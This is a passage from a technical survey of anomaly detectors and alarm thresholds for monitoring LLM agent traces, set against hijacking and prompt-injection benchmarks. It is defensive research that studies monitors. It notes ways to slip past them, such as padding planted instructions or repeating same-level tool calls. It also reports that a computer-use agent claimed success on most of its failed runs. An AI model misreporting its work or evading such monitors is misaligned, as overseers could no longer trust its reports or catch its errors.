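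Zavrak's result has a weakness too. In RAS-Eval, the benchmark he used, eight different models produced the normal sessions, while all the attacks targeted one model, GLM-4-Flash. A classifier could therefore do well partly by learning which model wrote a session's arguments.

### A recurrent network that checks fit and order

Advani's next attempt was to retrain the embedding model so that each task's embedding was close to that of its own trace. This raised F1 to about 0.82, but the detector still ignored order and coped badly with a mixture of trace formats. His final design, Trajectory Guard, reads the steps one at a time:

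1. An embedding model turns the task and each step into lists of 384 numbers.
2. A small network shortens the task's list to 128 numbers.
3. A recurrent encoder reads the steps in order. It keeps a summary of 128 numbers and updates it after every step.
4. A recurrent decoder tries to rebuild the original series of steps from the final summary alone.

The training data contain only good traces, 5,752 of them. Training minimises a loss with two parts:

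loss = fit loss + 0.5 × reconstruction loss.

The fit loss teaches the network which traces suit which tasks. For each task, it compares the task's own trace with another task's trace:

fit loss = max(0, distance to own trace − distance to other trace + 1).

Suppose a task is 0.4 from its own trace and 1.1 from another task's. The loss is 0.4 − 1.1 + 1 = 0.3, and it reaches zero once the other trace is at least 1.4 away. The reconstruction loss is the average squared difference between the original steps and the rebuilt ones. A network that has learned to rebuild good traces should make larger errors on a trace with steps that are in a strange order or don't belong.

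Advani retrained the network with each part of the loss alone:

| Training objective | F1 |
| --- | --- |
| Fit between task and trace | 0.82 |
| Reconstruction | 0.75 |
| Both | 0.92 |

Both parts contribute, but the comparison doesn't show how much the order of steps matters, because all three versions read the steps in order. A version that read the steps in shuffled order would have tested this.

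Advani made the bad traces by giving GPT-5 good ones and asking it to insert one to three wrong steps. In a telecoms example, a customer wants to check roaming charges, add international calling, upgrade a phone and transfer a business line. The bad version adds a search for new apps and a check for tower maintenance. He also tested the detector on two outside collections, the attacks in RAS-Eval and the multi-agent failures in the Who&When benchmark.

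| Detector | F1 on generated anomalies | Recall on RAS-Eval | Recall on Who&When | Milliseconds per trace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trajectory Guard | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 32 |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 603 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 735 |
| DeepSeek V3.2-Exp | 0.85 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 557 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 892 |

Trajectory Guard is therefore about as accurate as the language models on the generated anomalies, and at least 17 times faster. Without a graphics card it takes 161 milliseconds, still faster than any of the language models. Its precision of 0.94 and recall of 0.91 on the generated set imply that it flagged about 5% of normal traces.

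The outside tests are much less informative because they contained only anomalous traces, as did the red-team test of TraceAegis. A network trained on other formats may rebuild any unfamiliar trace badly, even a normal one. According to Zavrak, RAS-Eval also has 605 normal sessions, so it should have been possible to test for false alarms.

Length is also a problem in the generated set, because inserting steps makes the bad traces longer than the good ones they came from. Advani doesn't report how well a count of steps would tell them apart. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) found that the number of steps alone separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.72 in 660 runs of a customer service agent.

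Trajectory Guard also gets worse on longer traces. Its F1 falls from 0.96 for traces of 2 to 5 steps to 0.87 for those of 11 or more. It summarises every trace in 128 numbers, so the decoder rebuilds long traces less accurately even when they are good, and the detector raises more false alarms. Real sessions can be far longer than 11 steps. The debugging runs Modgil replayed had 25 to 59 actions each.

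A detector can score each step separately and use the worst score, to avoid missing an odd step in a long trace. Naagarajan and Streif scored steps using the agent model's internal activations, the numbers it computes before choosing each action. They measured how far each step was from the average of successful runs, and their detector reached an AUROC of 0.79. The method needs no labelled failures, but it needs access to the model's activations, which customers of a commercial provider don't have.

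### Finding the faulty step

When a detector flags a 40-step session, somebody still has to find out what went wrong. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind TraceAegis, trained a language model to identify the first faulty step so that the agent could return to the point before the error and try again.

They made their training data, called TrajBench, from good traces in mathematics, reasoning, programming, web browsing and simulated household tasks. For each trace, they picked a step, usually in the middle, and inserted an error. A language model then wrote the rest of the trace as if the agent had continued from the error. The errors are of three types:

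- **Task failure:** the agent reasons wrongly, or calls the wrong tool or uses invalid arguments.
- **Inefficiency:** the agent reaches its goal but repeats steps or takes a detour.
- **Unwarranted continuation:** the agent carries on when the task is impossible or already complete.

This method locates every error without manual labelling. It produced 31,742 bad traces, each paired with its original, for a total of 63,484 traces. Reviewers checked 500 of them and agreed with the error type in 96.2% and the location in 94.5%.

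TrajAD is Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned on these traces. The table compares it with untuned models. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for normal and anomalous traces.

| Model | Macro-F1 | Faulty step correctly identified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3-Mini | 30.7% | 3.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.9% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.4% | 5.5% |
| TrajAD | 81.8% | 53.8% |

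The paper doesn't report a separate false-positive rate. Its claim that general-purpose models fail at this task regardless of size rests on a comparison of only small models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

The gap in the last column is also hard to interpret. To get credit, a model has to give the right step number and describe the error in words that resemble the reference text. Liu and colleagues added the second condition because models could score about 71.5% on step numbers alone, often without identifying the real error. But they measure resemblance by matching characters rather than meaning. An untuned model that found the right step and described the error correctly in its own words could therefore fail, while TrajAD had learned from tens of thousands of reference descriptions.

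Always guessing the same position can work well on other benchmarks too. Naagarajan and Streif found that naming the last step was correct 67% to 96% of the time across the benchmarks they examined, because of how people had written the labels. When they limited the test to failures whose decisive step they could confirm by replaying the run, the rule's accuracy fell to near chance. TrajBench's errors are mostly in the middle, so naming the last step wouldn't help there, but Liu and colleagues don't report how accurate the best fixed position would be.

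TrajAD isn't a baseline method in the usual sense, because it learns from labelled errors. It was tested only on the three types of error it was trained on, so the results don't show how it handles other types. When Liu and colleagues left household tasks out of its training, it still detected errors in them almost as well, with a macro-F1 of 83.1% compared with 83.8% when those tasks were included. It was worse at locating the faulty step, which it found in 38.3% of cases rather than 52.5%. However, the same procedure had created the errors in every domain, so the household errors were made in the same way as those in training.

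More data didn't reliably help. Macro-F1 peaked at 85.3% with 50,000 traces and fell to 81.8% with the full set. Liu and colleagues blame negative transfer, meaning that training on some examples made the model worse at others. How they split the data could also matter. They held out 10% of the samples from each task but don't say whether they kept each bad trace together with its original. If they split at random, about 90% of the test traces would have their counterpart in the training data.

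### Knowing about attacks and recognising them

Del Rosario also fine-tuned a language model, an 8-billion-parameter one that already specialised in security. He trained it on 45,825 examples from 18 public collections and 35,026 artificial OpenTelemetry traces, which record the tool calls and timestamps of several agents at work. After the main training, he added 111 examples on the risks of agents and 30 difficult ones aimed at the model's remaining weaknesses.

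Del Rosario's main result, a rise in accuracy from 42.9% to 74.3%, comes from a multiple-choice test of 70 security questions. The tuned model's accuracy was 30% on the 30 traces that produced the 67% false-positive rate mentioned earlier. Del Rosario doesn't report the original model's results on these traces, so it isn't clear whether training improved detection or made it worse.

He then changed the prompt to reduce the false alarms, but none of the error rates changed. He told the model that most business workflows are benign, listed the signs of normal and malicious activity, and included a solved example of the routine report that the model had misclassified as data theft.

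Del Rosario attributes the false alarms to the training data, which he estimates was about 90% focused on attacks. The model may have learned to treat any series of several actions as suspicious. He plans to retrain it on 80,000 benign and 80,000 malicious workflows, aiming for a false-positive rate below 35%. Even that rate would be high for an operator with thousands of normal sessions a day.

### Test anomalies written by language models

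Language models wrote most of the anomalies in these studies. GPT-5 inserted the wrong steps for Trajectory Guard, another language model continued the broken traces in TrajBench, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated Del Rosario's artificial traces. SafetyDrift's traces come from an agent that chose its own actions, but in a simulation designed to offer many opportunities to leak data. A detector can do well on generated data by learning patterns specific to the generator, and such a result is weak evidence of how the detector will handle a real fault.

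Abbasi and colleagues found clear signs of this in AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 traces generated by Llama 3.3 70B. Each category of trace came from its own template. A classifier that used only word frequencies separated attacks from other traces almost perfectly. One of its strongest clues was the token "2026", which appears in 74% of benign training traces but only 5% of attacked ones. Removing all digits hardly changed the result, because the templates differed in many other words.

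They then took detectors trained on AgentDrift and tested them on recorded agent runs from AgentDojo. The table gives the AUROC in each case, along with the result of training on AgentDojo itself.

| Detector | AgentDrift | AgentDojo, trained on AgentDrift | AgentDojo, trained on AgentDojo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recurrent network on tool names and behaviour | 0.936 | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Step embeddings read in order by a transformer | 0.998 | 0.481 | 0.956 |
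| Word frequencies | 0.999 | 0.520 | 0.996 |

Every detector trained on AgentDrift did no better than chance on the recorded AgentDojo runs. Training on artificial data is one possible cause, but AgentDojo also has different tools, attacks and definitions of success, and the recurrent network in particular depends on knowing the tools. The runs can be classified, since a released monitor that wasn't trained on either benchmark reached an AUROC of 0.93 by asking a language model whether each action serves the user's request.

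The length of tool responses was another clue, because attacked traces in AgentDrift have unusually short responses, even at steps where nothing bad happens. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to each planted instruction, the recurrent network's recall fell from 68% to zero. They didn't check whether the longer instructions would still fool an agent.

Detectors can also learn shortcuts from recorded runs. The word-frequency classifier's AUROC of 0.996 within AgentDojo is mainly due to five fixed phrases that the benchmark uses in its attacks but a real attacker wouldn't. At least one of these phrases appears in 99.6% of the compromised traces, and none of them appears in the benign ones.

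The model that plays the simulated user can also affect a detector's performance. Naagarajan and Streif tested a detector that compares the text of a run with the text of successful runs. Its AUROC was 0.81 when GPT-4o played the customer and 0.55 when a local open model did, with the agent's settings unchanged. The detector based on internal activations scored 0.78 and 0.81 in the same two conditions, so the change mainly affected the text-based detector.

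Splitting the data by task stops a detector from scoring well by recognising which tasks the benchmark used for attacks. Using only tool names, argument codes and response lengths, Zavrak's detector had an AUROC of 0.90 with random splits, where the same tasks appeared in training and testing. On entirely new tasks its AUROC fell to 0.64, so much of its apparent skill with random splits came from recognising the tasks. Adding the content of arguments and responses raised the AUROC on new tasks to 0.89.

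Inserted errors may also differ in kind from the errors agents actually make. In Naagarajan and Streif's customer service runs, most failures were omissions, in which the agent stopped early or handed the customer to a person while it could still have completed the task. Only 66 of 596 failures (11%) contained an action that made success impossible. Every bad trace in a test like TrajBench contains a wrong step to find, but most of these failures have no such step.

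## How hierarchical and sequence detectors differ in what they catch

A hierarchical detector and a sequence detector can learn from the same sessions and still disagree about a new one. Suppose both learn from sessions in which the clinic agent sees only patients with a single complaint. In each session, the agent looks up keywords (A1), asks for a recommendation (A2) and fetches one checklist, for orthopaedics (B), ear-nose-and-throat (C) or psychiatry (M). The three paths are A1-A2-B, A1-A2-C and A1-A2-M, with 100 sessions each.

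Then a patient with a sore throat and anxiety arrives, and the agent correctly calls A1, A2, C and M. TraceAegis places A1 on level 1, A2 on level 2 and all three checklists on level 3, so the levels in this trace never decrease. It splits the trace into two execution units, A1-A2-C and A1-A2-M. Both occurred in training, so the session passes the structural check.

By contrast, a transition table would probably raise a false alarm on the session. In training, C was always the last step, so the step from C to M has a probability of zero and the session scores minus infinity. With six possible next steps, adding one to every count raises the probability to only 1 in 106. The session then scores −8.4, compared with −1.7 for a normal session with one complaint.

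More training data would help, but it would have to include every pair of checklists in both orders. The clinic's 18 departments form 306 ordered pairs. If 1,000 training sessions had two complaints each, with every ordered pair equally likely, about 4% of the pairs would still be missing. An operator could instead give all the checklists one label, so that the table only has to record that one checklist can follow another. But the operator would then be deciding by hand which tools are interchangeable, whereas TraceAegis tries to learn this.

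TraceAegis accepts calls in a new order only within a level, and it can still make mistakes there. Suppose the purchasing agent handles a laptop and a training course together, completing each stage for both before starting the next. The algorithm forms every path that takes one call from each level. This gives eight distinct paths by tool name, six of which mix the equipment and service divisions. If the training data contain only single requests, those six are unfamiliar and the session fails the structural check. Including one such batch in the training data makes all eight paths normal, but the check can then no longer catch a laptop request that crosses into the service division.

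### Harmful sessions that pass the structural check

The tolerance that helps the patient with two complaints also lets some harmful sessions pass. The examples below follow from Liu and colleagues' published algorithm and are not measured results.

Suppose the clinic agent calls A1 and A2, then fetches the orthopaedics checklist forty times. The levels never decrease and every unit is A1-A2-B, so the session passes the check. The repeated fetches mostly waste money, but the purchasing agent's lowest level contains the tools that submit requests, so there the same check would accept forty submissions of one order. The content rules might not catch the duplicates either, because they examine one unit at a time and each copy of the order looks correct.

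A transition table would flag the second fetch if one checklist fetch had never directly followed another in training. The table is less reliable for agents that often repeat a step. The invented coding agent follows one search with another 40% of the time. If it searches forty times, edits, runs the code and stops, its average score is −1.3 per transition, so the session looks more normal than one that merely ends without a test, which scores −2.3. A limit on calls per session would catch both the forty searches and the forty orders, so it makes sense to run a count alongside either detector.

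Two tools on the same level can also be harmless separately but suspicious together. Suppose that in training, an office assistant looks up an employee and then either reads the person's salary or sends an email, but never both. TraceAegis puts the salary and email tools on level 2. If the agent later looks up an employee, reads the salary and then sends an email, TraceAegis passes the session because both units are familiar. A transition table flags it because the agent had never sent an email after reading a salary. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) describes the general problem that a series of individually permitted actions can break a rule, even without an attacker.

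The transition table flags both the salary email and the patient with two complaints because each combines two steps that the table has no record of occurring together. It cannot distinguish the dangerous combination from the harmless one. TraceAegis accepts both because its splitting algorithm treats all tools on the same level as independent.

Under the paper's formal definition, two tools are interchangeable only if past sessions contain them in both orders. The algorithm doesn't enforce this. A version that did would catch the salary email, but it would also flag the patient with two complaints until both orders had appeared in training.

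### Practical differences

The table compares TraceAegis with a transition table and with Trajectory Guard, Advani's recurrent network. The F1 scores, training-set sizes and time in milliseconds come from the two papers' tests. The other entries follow from how the detectors work.

| | TraceAegis | Transition table | Trajectory Guard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New order of familiar steps | Accepts it within a level, flags a return to a higher level | Flags steps it hasn't seen together | Not tested separately |
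| Repeated calls | Accepts any number on one level | Flags them if repeats are rare in training | Not tested separately |
| Long traces | Loops merge the levels | An average can hide one odd step | F1 falls from 0.96 (2–5 steps) to 0.87 (11 or more) |
| Wrong content | Checks arguments and responses against rules | Can't detect it | Can detect it from the text of the steps |
| Explanation of an alarm | Wrong order, unfamiliar unit or failed condition | Least likely transition | One score for the whole trace |
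| Training data | Normal traces, apparently 1,000 per agent | Enough normal traces to cover the common transitions | 5,752 good traces |
| Running cost | Fast lookup, then language-model calls | Fast lookup | 32 milliseconds on a graphics card |

The computation needed for TraceAegis's content check could grow quickly in long sessions. If a session has ten calls on each of three levels, the algorithm forms 1,000 combinations. A language model might have to check each one, even though many may have the same tool names, because their arguments and responses can differ.

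TraceAegis gives the most useful explanations. It produces findings an analyst can act on, such as "the report came before the check", and for a content error the language model also writes a reason. A transition table shows which step was unlikely, but not what was wrong with it.

### The closest published comparison

No published study seems to test a hierarchical detector and a sequence detector on the same traces. Abbasi et al. and Zavrak each discuss TraceAegis and Trajectory Guard but did not run either. *Skynet* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2026) comes closest by comparing TraceAegis with detectors that represent each session as a graph.

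The paper's own detector, Skynet, learns only from normal sessions. It converts each session's graph into a list of numbers, sorts the normal sessions into 150 clusters, and flags any new session that is too far from the nearest cluster. The table shows four of the seven detectors in the test. F-GAE is a general detector of unusual graphs, and GUARDIAN is the system that traces how errors spread between agents.

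| Detector | Recall on Agent-SafetyBench | Recall on AgentErrorBench | Recall on ATBench | False-positive rate per session |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skynet | 100% | 100% | 82.7% | 0.9% |
| F-GAE | 99.1% | 98.5% | 84.3% | 2.1% |
| TraceAegis | 96.4% | 94.5% | 34.6% | 3.4% |
| GUARDIAN | 100% | 100% | 18.3% | 0.2% |

These figures probably make detection look easier than it is. All the normal traces come from one collection of simulated household tasks, science experiments and web shopping, while the anomalies come from three other collections. A detector can therefore do well by recognising which collection a trace came from.

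Zavrak's results support this suspicion. He trained classifiers on safe and unsafe traces that all came from ATBench. His best classifier had an AUROC of 0.78 and found 61% of unsafe traces while flagging 21% of safe ones. Skynet found a larger share of ATBench's unsafe traces with far fewer false alarms, although it had no labelled examples. The difference in sources is a likely reason.

TraceAegis's low recall on ATBench is also hard to interpret. ATBench contains 2,084 tools, and few of them can have appeared in the household, science and shopping tasks. The published structural check would therefore flag almost every ATBench trace as an unfamiliar path. A recall of 35% suggests that Zhang and colleagues tested a modified version. They gave all the baselines the same graph inputs, and if those lacked arguments and responses, the content rules would have had little to check.

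### Features matter more than architecture

Zavrak's May 2026 study separates a detector's input from how the detector processes it. He represented each session as a graph, linking each call to the next one and to any later call whose arguments repeated text from its response. Some detectors used only metadata: the tool's name, a code computed from the arguments, and the response length. Others used embeddings of the arguments and responses.

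Switching from metadata to content features raised the AUROC of GraphSAGE, a neural network that uses the links, from 0.64 to 0.917. Changing the architecture made much less difference. The table shows the results with content features on tasks absent from training.

| Detector | Uses links between calls | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | No | 0.975 |
| Random forest (decision trees) | No | 0.974 |
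| Logistic regression | No | 0.917 |
| GraphSAGE | Yes | 0.917 |
| Graph convolutional network | Yes | 0.902 |
| Neural network without links | No | 0.896 |
| Graph attention network | Yes | 0.891 |
| Linear support vector machine | No | 0.891 |

The four neural networks differed by less than three points, and the one without links fell in the middle. The decision trees did best, although their only inputs were averages and maximums over each session, which carry no information about order.

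This is partly because the attacks in RAS-Eval mostly replace arguments and falsify responses without changing which tools the agent calls, so a detector of unusual call orders has little to find. In the benchmark for TraceAegis, by contrast, half of the anomalies are designed to follow an unfamiliar path. How detectors rank on either benchmark therefore depends as much on its attacks as on the detectors.

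Content features also miss some attacks. GraphSAGE caught 87% of cases where an attack changed both arguments and responses, but only 37% of the 57 cases where it changed just the arguments, for example by swapping one file path for another. A wrong path can have almost the same embedding as the right one.

The inflation from random splits described earlier is also smaller for detectors that read content. Compared with a split by task, a random split raised the AUROC by 10.1 points for these detectors and by 25.8 points for those that read metadata. Abbasi and colleagues cite the same study under the name MCPShield and also give a maximum gap of 25.8 points.

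The size of the gap is uncertain. RAS-Eval has only 80 tasks, so each test used about 16, and GraphSAGE's AUROC with metadata had a standard deviation of 0.106 over three runs.

Testing on unseen tasks doesn't always lower the score. On AgentDrift's artificial traces, a classifier that used only tool counts had an AUROC of 0.777 on the standard test and 0.788 on unseen tasks. All tasks in an AgentDrift domain share one set of tools, so a new task adds no new tools, whereas RAS-Eval's tasks use different sets.

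### When the agent gets new tools

Abbasi and colleagues tested the effect of new tools directly in their October 2026 study. They used tool coverage, the share of tool calls in the test data that use a tool seen in normal training sessions. Coverage counts calls, so one new tool that the agent uses constantly lowers coverage more than several new tools it rarely uses.

AgentDrift suits this test because its five domains (email, banking, web, coding and medical) have 103 tools in total and share none of them. The standard test set has 831 hijacked sessions and 825 others, of which 225 are harmless sessions that are deliberately hard to classify. Abbasi and colleagues trained these detectors, among others:

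- a behaviour classifier that uses the ten features that don't identify individual tools, such as the number of calls and response length
- a combined classifier that adds the number of calls to each tool
- a recurrent network that reads the tool names in order and also uses the ten features
- a step-embedding detector that reads the text of every step, modelled on a published system called DriftNet.

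They then hid a random share of the tool names in the test data and changed nothing else. In a separate test, they trained on four domains and tested on the fifth. They set each threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data.

| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, all names hidden | AUROC, new domain (average of five) | False-positive rate, all known | False-positive rate, all hidden |
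| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour | 0.830 | 0.830 | 0.840 | 28% | 28% |
| Combined | 0.879 | 0.787 | 0.798 | 19% | 66% |
| Recurrent network | 0.936 | 0.674 | 0.693 | 5% | 74% |
| Recurrent network with dropout | 0.943 | 0.794 | 0.808 | 5–7% | 5–7% |
| Step embeddings | 0.998 | – | 0.934 | 0.1% | – |

The recurrent network performs best when all tools are known, followed by the combined classifier and then the behaviour classifier. This order reverses when all tool names are hidden. At 48% coverage, the combined classifier has an AUROC of 0.825 and the behaviour classifier 0.830, which is within the margin of error. The recurrent network also loses its lead over the combined classifier somewhere between 78% and 48% coverage. In this benchmark, information about individual tools no longer helps these detectors once about half of an agent's calls go to new tools.

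The detectors fail because they receive inputs that were absent from their training data. When every tool is new, all the tool counts in the combined classifier are zero. This unfamiliar pattern raises the classifier's estimated odds of an attack to between five and seven times those for an average training session, which explains the false alarms.

This shift is the same for every session, so it doesn't change their ranking. The ranking gets worse because it now depends only on the weights for the ten behavioural features. Those weights were fitted together with the tool counts, and they do worse alone than the weights of a classifier trained without tool counts.

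The recurrent network has a special code for unknown tools, but no training session contained an unknown tool, so the network never learned how to handle the code. On domains with new tools, the network raised the log-odds of an attack for normal sessions by 6.5 on average, which multiplies the odds by more than 600.

Dropout fixes most of this by training the detectors on data with missing tool names. Abbasi and colleagues replaced each tool name with the code for an unknown tool 20% of the time. The recurrent network then no longer ranked below the combined classifier in new domains, and it did no worse on known tools. For the combined classifier, they added a copy of the training data with all tool counts set to zero, which raised its average AUROC on new domains to 0.834, almost the same as the behaviour classifier's.

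Dropout only partly fixes the problem, since the behaviour classifier still has the highest AUROC of the three when all the tools are new. Thresholds can also fail even when all inputs are known. The step-embedding detector ranked sessions well in every new domain, but its false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to between 5% and 11% in three of them. In the other two, its recall fell to 35% and 62%.

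AgentDrift is an extreme case because its domains share no tools. When Abbasi and colleagues left out one group of tasks at a time from AgentDojo's recorded runs, the combined classifier didn't consistently score below the behaviour classifier, so the crossing point near 50% may differ for other agents.

In their audit of earlier evaluations, they note that TraceAegis wasn't tested under changed conditions or on a second benchmark, but they leave it out of their own experiments. Its algorithm suggests that it would be even more sensitive to new tools, because any new tool creates an unfamiliar unit and a single call to one is enough to flag the session. At 90% coverage, a nine-call session has a 61% chance of containing at least one call to a new tool if such calls are spread at random. The real share of flagged sessions would probably be lower, because new tools usually appear together in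 certain tasks.

### Moving to a different benchmark

All five types of detector trained on AgentDrift performed at about chance level on AgentDojo, with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.52. New tools can't fully explain this. Tool coverage on AgentDojo is only 7.5%, but the behaviour classifier doesn't use tool names and its AUROC was still 0.48. The step-embedding detector also failed on AgentDojo, although it had handled new domains within AgentDrift well. At its original threshold, the combined classifier flagged 22.4% of normal runs and 22.5% of hijacked ones.

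Abbasi and colleagues used 392 normal and 2,294 hijacked runs from AgentDojo, and one version of GPT-4o produced 81% of the hijacked runs. This imbalance doesn't explain the failure, because the combined classifier's AUROC was still 0.49 after they adjusted for it.

Meta's AlignmentCheck was the monitor that did work on AgentDojo. It prompts a language model to check each action against the user's request, and it was not trained on either benchmark. Its AUROC was 0.930 with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Meta had already evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo, so these scores may be somewhat inflated.

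A trained detector can still be better on the agent it was trained for. On AgentDrift with known tools, the recurrent network had an AUROC of 0.936, compared with 0.856 for AlignmentCheck with Llama, but AlignmentCheck did better in each of the five new domains. AlignmentCheck depends on informative tool names, and hiding them all lowered its AUROC on AgentDrift from 0.856 to 0.765.

AlignmentCheck can't replace a baseline in every setting. It needs the user's request, which the gateway logs used in TraceAegis don't contain, and it calls a language model at every step. It could also miss the misuse of a stolen account, because the thief's request would look like the user's own and the agent's actions would serve it. A baseline of the real user's habits might detect the change in behaviour.

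## Turning scores into alarms

A detector can rank sessions well and still fail at the threshold its operator needs. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested a monitor that reads a model's activations to predict whether an agent will carry out a planted instruction. The monitor's AUROC was 0.922, but at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed.

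### Three ways to choose a threshold

Advani chose the threshold for Trajectory Guard, his recurrent network, by maximising F1 on a validation set with equal numbers of good and bad traces. This balances false alarms against misses as if half of all sessions were anomalous. When anomalies are rarer, the best threshold is higher.

In this invented example, a detector's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their mean is 0 for normal sessions and 3 for anomalous ones. F1 is highest at a threshold of about 1.45 if half the sessions are anomalous, and at about 2.8 if only 1% are. The last two columns assume 10,000 sessions, 100 of them anomalous.

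| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | F1, half anomalous | F1, 1% anomalous | Anomalies caught | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.45 | 94% | 7.4% | 0.93 | 0.20 | 94 | 728 |
| 2.8 | 58% | 0.26% | 0.73 | 0.63 | 58 | 25 |

In this deployment, almost nine in ten of the lower threshold's alarms are false, although it looks clearly better on a balanced set. If Trajectory Guard kept its test recall of 91% and false-positive rate of about 5%, it would catch 91 of the 100 anomalies and raise nearly 500 false alarms.

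Abbasi and colleagues set the threshold at the 20th percentile of the training attacks' scores, so that it catches 80% of those attacks. The threshold doesn't depend on the attack rate, but the operator can't control the false-positive rate, which ranged from zero to 28% for their trained detectors on known tools. The method also assumes that future attacks will score like the known ones. Abbasi and colleagues' recurrent network caught only 68% of test attacks, even though these came from the same benchmark as the training attacks.

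The third method fixes the share of normal sessions that the detector may flag. To flag 5%, the operator scores a set of normal sessions and picks the threshold that 5% of them exceed. This needs no attack examples, but it gives no control over recall. It also assumes that the set contains no undetected attacks and that future normal sessions will resemble it. In Gao's test, thresholds set for a 10% false-alarm rate produced rates between 18.7% and 20.0%.

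An operator who can't tell which sessions are normal could set the alarm threshold to flag a fixed share of all sessions. Abbasi and colleagues tried this on domains with new tools, using 200 unlabelled sessions to set a threshold that restored the detector's earlier alarm rate. The combined classifier's false-positive rate fell from at least 50% in every new domain to an average of 22–31%. But the recurrent network's recall would have been 12–27% if only 2% of sessions had contained attacks.

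### How many normal sessions a threshold needs

Suppose the operator sets the threshold at the highest score among m normal sessions. The true false-positive rate exceeds a budget of α only if none of the m sessions came from the highest-scoring share α, and the chance of that is (1 − α)ᵐ. To be 95% confident of staying within the budget, the operator needs

m ≥ log 0.05 ÷ log(1 − α).

For a budget of 5%, this gives 59 sessions, as Gao notes. A 10% budget needs 29 and a 1% budget needs 299. The sessions must also be independent, so ten runs of the same task don't count as ten independent sessions. One of Gao's benchmarks had only 23 independent normal cases for calibration, too few even for a 10% budget, so Gao set no threshold for it.

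*ConfGuard* (2026) describes a monitor for industrial maintenance agents. Its guarantee is weaker because the budget holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With this guarantee, a 1% budget needs at least 99 calibration cases. The test had only 50 engines for calibration, so the procedure set the threshold to infinity and the monitor could never intervene.

Coarse scores can also stop a detector from raising any alarms. *PrefixGuard* (2026) describes a system that warns of agent failures by sorting unfinished runs into a limited number of risk states. With a 10% limit on false alarms, 25 of its 48 trained versions raised no alarm on any test run, because successful runs had reached the highest-risk state so often that flagging it would have exceeded that limit. The system worked best on the τ²-Bench benchmark, where one configuration had a recall of 84% and a false-positive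 rate of 8.8%.

### False alarms add up over a session

The false-positive rate per session rises with the number of steps, as in the purchasing agent's nine-call sessions. If a detector flags each of n normal steps independently with probability p, the chance that it flags the session at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| False-positive rate per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
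| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% |

To flag only 5% of normal 50-step sessions, the detector can flag only about one normal step in 1,000.

False alarms are rarely independent, because an unusual task tends to produce several odd steps. According to Gao, if a fraction p of steps raise false alarms and each session has n steps, the share of sessions with a false alarm lies between p, when the false alarms all fall in the same sessions, and n × p, when no session has more than one. With a 1% rate per step and 50 steps per session, that share is between 1% and 50%.

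Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, measured how per-call false alarms add up over sessions in which an agent refused to leak a secret. The sessions had a median of 23 calls, and the detector's nominal false-positive rate was 5% per call. If the false alarms had been independent, about 69% of the sessions would have contained at least one. The measured figure was 59%, because the false alarms clustered.

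Calibrating on whole sessions avoids this problem. *E-valuator* (2025) describes a procedure that records the highest score in each calibration session, then sets the threshold from those maximums. If 5% of normal sessions have a maximum above the threshold, the detector flags 5% of normal sessions, however the flags cluster. But if the agent later takes on longer tasks, the score has more chances to cross the threshold in each session, so the false-alarm rate rises.

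*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) compares this method with a stricter one that works for sessions of any length. The stricter method scores a run by how many times more likely the evidence so far is in a failed run than in a successful one. In a successful run, the chance that this ratio ever reaches 1/α is at most α, so a threshold of 20 limits false alarms to 5% of successful runs. The guarantee requires an accurate ratio, and the threshold can be too high for short sessions, in which the evidence has little time to build up.

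### What CURA reads from a computer-use agent

In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) calibrated an alarm on whole runs of an agent that operates an Ubuntu desktop. The agent, built on qwen3.7-plus, works from screenshots and uses a mouse, keyboard and code. It fully solved 290 of 361 tasks in the OSWorld benchmark. It claimed success at the end of 64 of the 71 failed runs and never reported a failure, so its own reports were useless as alarms.

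CURA detects failed tasks, not attacks. After each step it computes six numbers:

- how often the agent's reasoning in the last ten steps contained phrases such as "not working" or "going in circles"
- how unusual the step's duration, screen change, output length and reasoning length were, compared with successful steps of the same type
- how far the new screenshot differed from the one a simple predictor expected
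- how many tokens the agent wrote
- how widely its steps were spread over different screens
- how new the current screen was.

CURA scales each number by its normal range and adds up the results. It reverses the sign where a low value suggests trouble, as when an agent stops reaching new screens and may be stuck. The total feeds into a cumulative sum, as in the file-read example, with an allowance of 0.5 per step. The monitor makes no language-model calls, but it needs screenshots and the agent's written reasoning, which gateway logs don't contain.

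### Calibrating on successful runs

The threshold comes from Learn-then-Test, a general method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in *Learn then Test* (2021). For a 10% false-alarm budget, it works as follows:

1. Split the successful runs into two groups. Fit the models of normal behaviour on one group and then freeze them.
2. List possible thresholds from highest to lowest without looking at the other group, which is the calibration set.
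3. Start with the highest threshold and count the calibration runs that would raise an alarm at any step.
4. Check whether this count is low enough to rule out a true false-alarm rate above 10%, with at most a 5% chance of error.
5. If it is, try the next threshold. If it isn't, stop and use the last threshold that passed.

With 100 calibration runs, a threshold passes if it raises an alarm on at most four. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 10% would produce four or fewer alarms only 2.4% of the time, but five or fewer 5.8% of the time. Because of this margin for chance, the measured false-alarm rate is usually well below the budget.

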